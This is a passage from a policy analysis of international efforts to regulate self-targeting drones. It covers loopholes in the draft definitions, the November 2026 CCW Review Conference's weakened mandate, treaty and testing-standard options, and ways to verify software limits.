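During the drafting, one delegation objected to a proposal to exclude a weapon from the new text only if people had determined both the target and the moment of engagement. It argued that once people have determined the specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement (United Nations). A pilot who locks a drone onto a truck normally decides both, so neither version would cover the drone, even if jamming then cut the link and the pilot could no longer stop it. Lock-on guidance, the most common form of autonomy on cheap drones, would therefore remain subject to the ordinary laws of war but not to the new text.

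The description is based on capability, so the same drone would fall under it if it had a mode for selecting targets, even an unused one. An army could avoid this by keeping that mode in a separate software package and installing it only when needed. The US exemption for semi-autonomous weapons has the same weakness.

**Target selection inside a programmed area.** A drone that attacks any propane tank it finds is clearly covered. Russia could argue that the Zaporizhzhia drone was different because planners had picked the tanks at one gas station as a specific group, and the software only chose among them. That argument works only if the planners had identified those particular tanks. If they only expected the drone to find some tanks there, they had set a class of target. Outsiders would need the planning records to know which happened, because the drone's software could be identical either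 way.

Even if the description covers the drone, the text doesn't clearly forbid it. Russia could say that it controlled the drone indirectly by choosing the place, the time and the type of target. A requirement that the weapon can be deactivated would be harder to meet without an antenna, unless a timer counts as a way to deactivate it.

An automated interceptor falls outside the description if an operator confirms each target, however much of the chase is automatic. A person who approves attacks on 64 particular Shaheds already on radar may have determined a specific group, but an order to attack any Shahed that enters the zone during the night sets a class. In that case, whether the interceptor is covered depends on the description's reference to loss of life. An interceptor that can recognise only uncrewed drones might still kill people with debris, and it is unclear whether that is enough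 to meet the description. One that can also select crewed helicopters would be covered even if its owner bought it to shoot down Shaheds, because its purpose doesn't matter.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the most detailed account of the week. Løvold favours a treaty. Much of the bargaining took place in closed rooms, so parts of the account depend on what delegates said outside them.

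Early in the week, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, objectors had proposed alternatives to every important word, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new draft used the term "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain.

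Supporters of a treaty then made concessions. They accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" instead of the protocol. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow hadn't authorised negotiations of any kind. By 3.30 a.m. the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

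The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to do this. According to Jurist, a legal news service, states will decide only at the end whether the result becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party will then be able to block a binding protocol.

The United States also opposed a mandate for a treaty and preferred voluntary norms. In September it had asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. More expert work would be useful, since the group hasn't settled how to review modified weapons, but it would also postpone any decision about binding rules. Panama had instead argued in September that if states only repeated the old mandate, they should cut the group's meetings to five days a year.

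Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than support, so probably fewer than 98 states would accept strict rules.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that states hadn't agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument, and Løvold considers the conference a failure.

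The word "elaborate" may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty. The important difference is that the expert group has to write only "an instrument", not a convention, so a voluntary code of practice would fulfil its mandate.

### A protocol, a separate treaty or testing standards

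A protocol within the CCW could cover the states that matter most, since Russia, Ukraine, the United States and China all belong to the convention. But any of them can block it, so a protocol that passes will probably contain little that Russia or the United States dislikes. Each protocol also binds only the states that separately accept it, so some of the four might stay out even if negotiations succeed.

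States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. They did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either weapon. Russia, China and the United States have joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would still bind other countries' armies and manufacturers, and it might make self-targeting drones less acceptable in countries that don't join. But it would leave out the country that is using these drones most openly, and Ukraine's decision to leave the mine treaty shows that a state under attack may withdraw.

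The General Assembly could start treaty negotiations by majority vote. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution asking the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. Russia and the United States voted against it, though the United States had voted for the previous year's resolution.

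That majority would not automatically support leaving the CCW. South Africa wants a clear negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the discussions elsewhere. India and South Korea also oppose parallel processes. Supporters of a separate treaty would therefore have to persuade even governments that already favour binding rules.

Standards on testing would be less ambitious. States could agree to measure a detector's false alarms in fog, dusk and unfamiliar terrain, to repeat the tests after each update, and to give the results to the commander who approves the search area. The July draft already called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. A later version omitted the word "realistic", and one delegation asked the group to restore it because realistic simulations help people judge whether a weapon will comply with the law (United Nations).

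Allies can adopt voluntary standards without Russia's consent. An army could also write them into its contracts, so that a company has to pass the tests before it gets paid. But a government can ignore the standards when it is losing a war, which is when it is most tempted to use a poorly tested drone.

Support for voluntary rules is falling too. More than 60 countries endorsed a blueprint at a summit on military AI in Seoul in 2024, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its follow-up, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. CIGI dates the second agreement to 2025, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that the organisers postponed that summit to February 2026.

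States could pursue more than one of these options. Switzerland said in September that it was open to combining binding and non-binding elements. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that treating the talks as "ban or bust" may hide points on which states agree. States could, for example, combine a short binding rule against targeting people with voluntary standards for testing the software that targets vehicles. However, Russia refused even the words "prohibitions and restrictions", although they would have left the content of any prohibition to be decided later.

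### Verifying a limit that lies in software

Limits on self-targeting drones would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, or on chemical weapons, which they can test for. A self-targeting drone may look exactly like a piloted one, and a crew can change its software in minutes. The table shows what investigators could learn about compliance with four possible rules.

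| Possible rule | Evidence that could reveal a violation | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Every drone must be able to receive a stop command | A wreck with no antenna or cable | Whether a drone with an antenna would have obeyed |
| No autonomous attacks on people | A target list in readable code | Whether "person" marks a target or tells the drone to hold back |
| Limits on area and flight time | Stored routes and settings | What settings the crew used on other flights |
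| A maximum false-alarm rate | An independent test on new images | Whether the army uses the version that passed |

A rule requiring a radio link would be the easiest to check, because part of the evidence is physical. But it would forbid far more than self-targeting drones. A Shahed on a programmed route may have no link, and an ordinary cruise missile has none once it is flying to fixed coordinates. Many states would reject such a rule, and an exception for fixed coordinates would again require investigators to examine the software.

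The rule against targeting people is hard to verify because software needs to recognise people in order to avoid them. A careful developer and a reckless one may both include the class "person", so to tell them apart, investigators would have to read the code that decides what to do after a detection.

Captured drones can provide evidence in wartime, as the Molniya did. If 5 percent of an army's drones broke a rule, investigators would need to read the software on 59 randomly sampled drones to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, since 0.95^59 is just under 5 percent. If only one wreck in ten had a readable computer, they would need about 590 wrecks. Encryption could make every computer unreadable, and the sample would rarely be random, because it would consist mainly of drones that crashed without exploding.

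States could help investigators without handing over their code. A government could calculate a digital fingerprint of each approved version of its drone software, including the target list and threshold, and deposit the fingerprint with an international body. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't reveal what the file contains. If investigators recovered a drone and could read its software, they could check whether it matched an approved version.

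Matching software fingerprints might overcome part of Türkiye's objection that nobody should have to share source code or training data. Computers could easily handle the fingerprints even if every system changed weekly. But a match would show only that the government had approved the software, not that it was lawful or accurate. A government that expected to break the rules could approve a bad version or refuse to take part.

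An outside laboratory could check the software's accuracy by running the approved version on images its developers had never seen. The laboratory would also learn which conditions make the software fail, and an enemy with that information could hide its vehicles or place decoys more effectively. Ukraine might accept such tests by an ally that already shares its data, but it would be very unlikely to let an inspector from a neutral country keep a working copy during the war.

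The treaty on anti-personnel mines works without routine inspections partly because people can find a mine, photograph it as evidence that it was used, and often identify its type. A self-targeting drone usually destroys its computer when it explodes, and a government can claim that a pilot was flying it. Campaigners could put public pressure on governments over these drones, as they did over mines, but they would first have to establish what each drone's software did.
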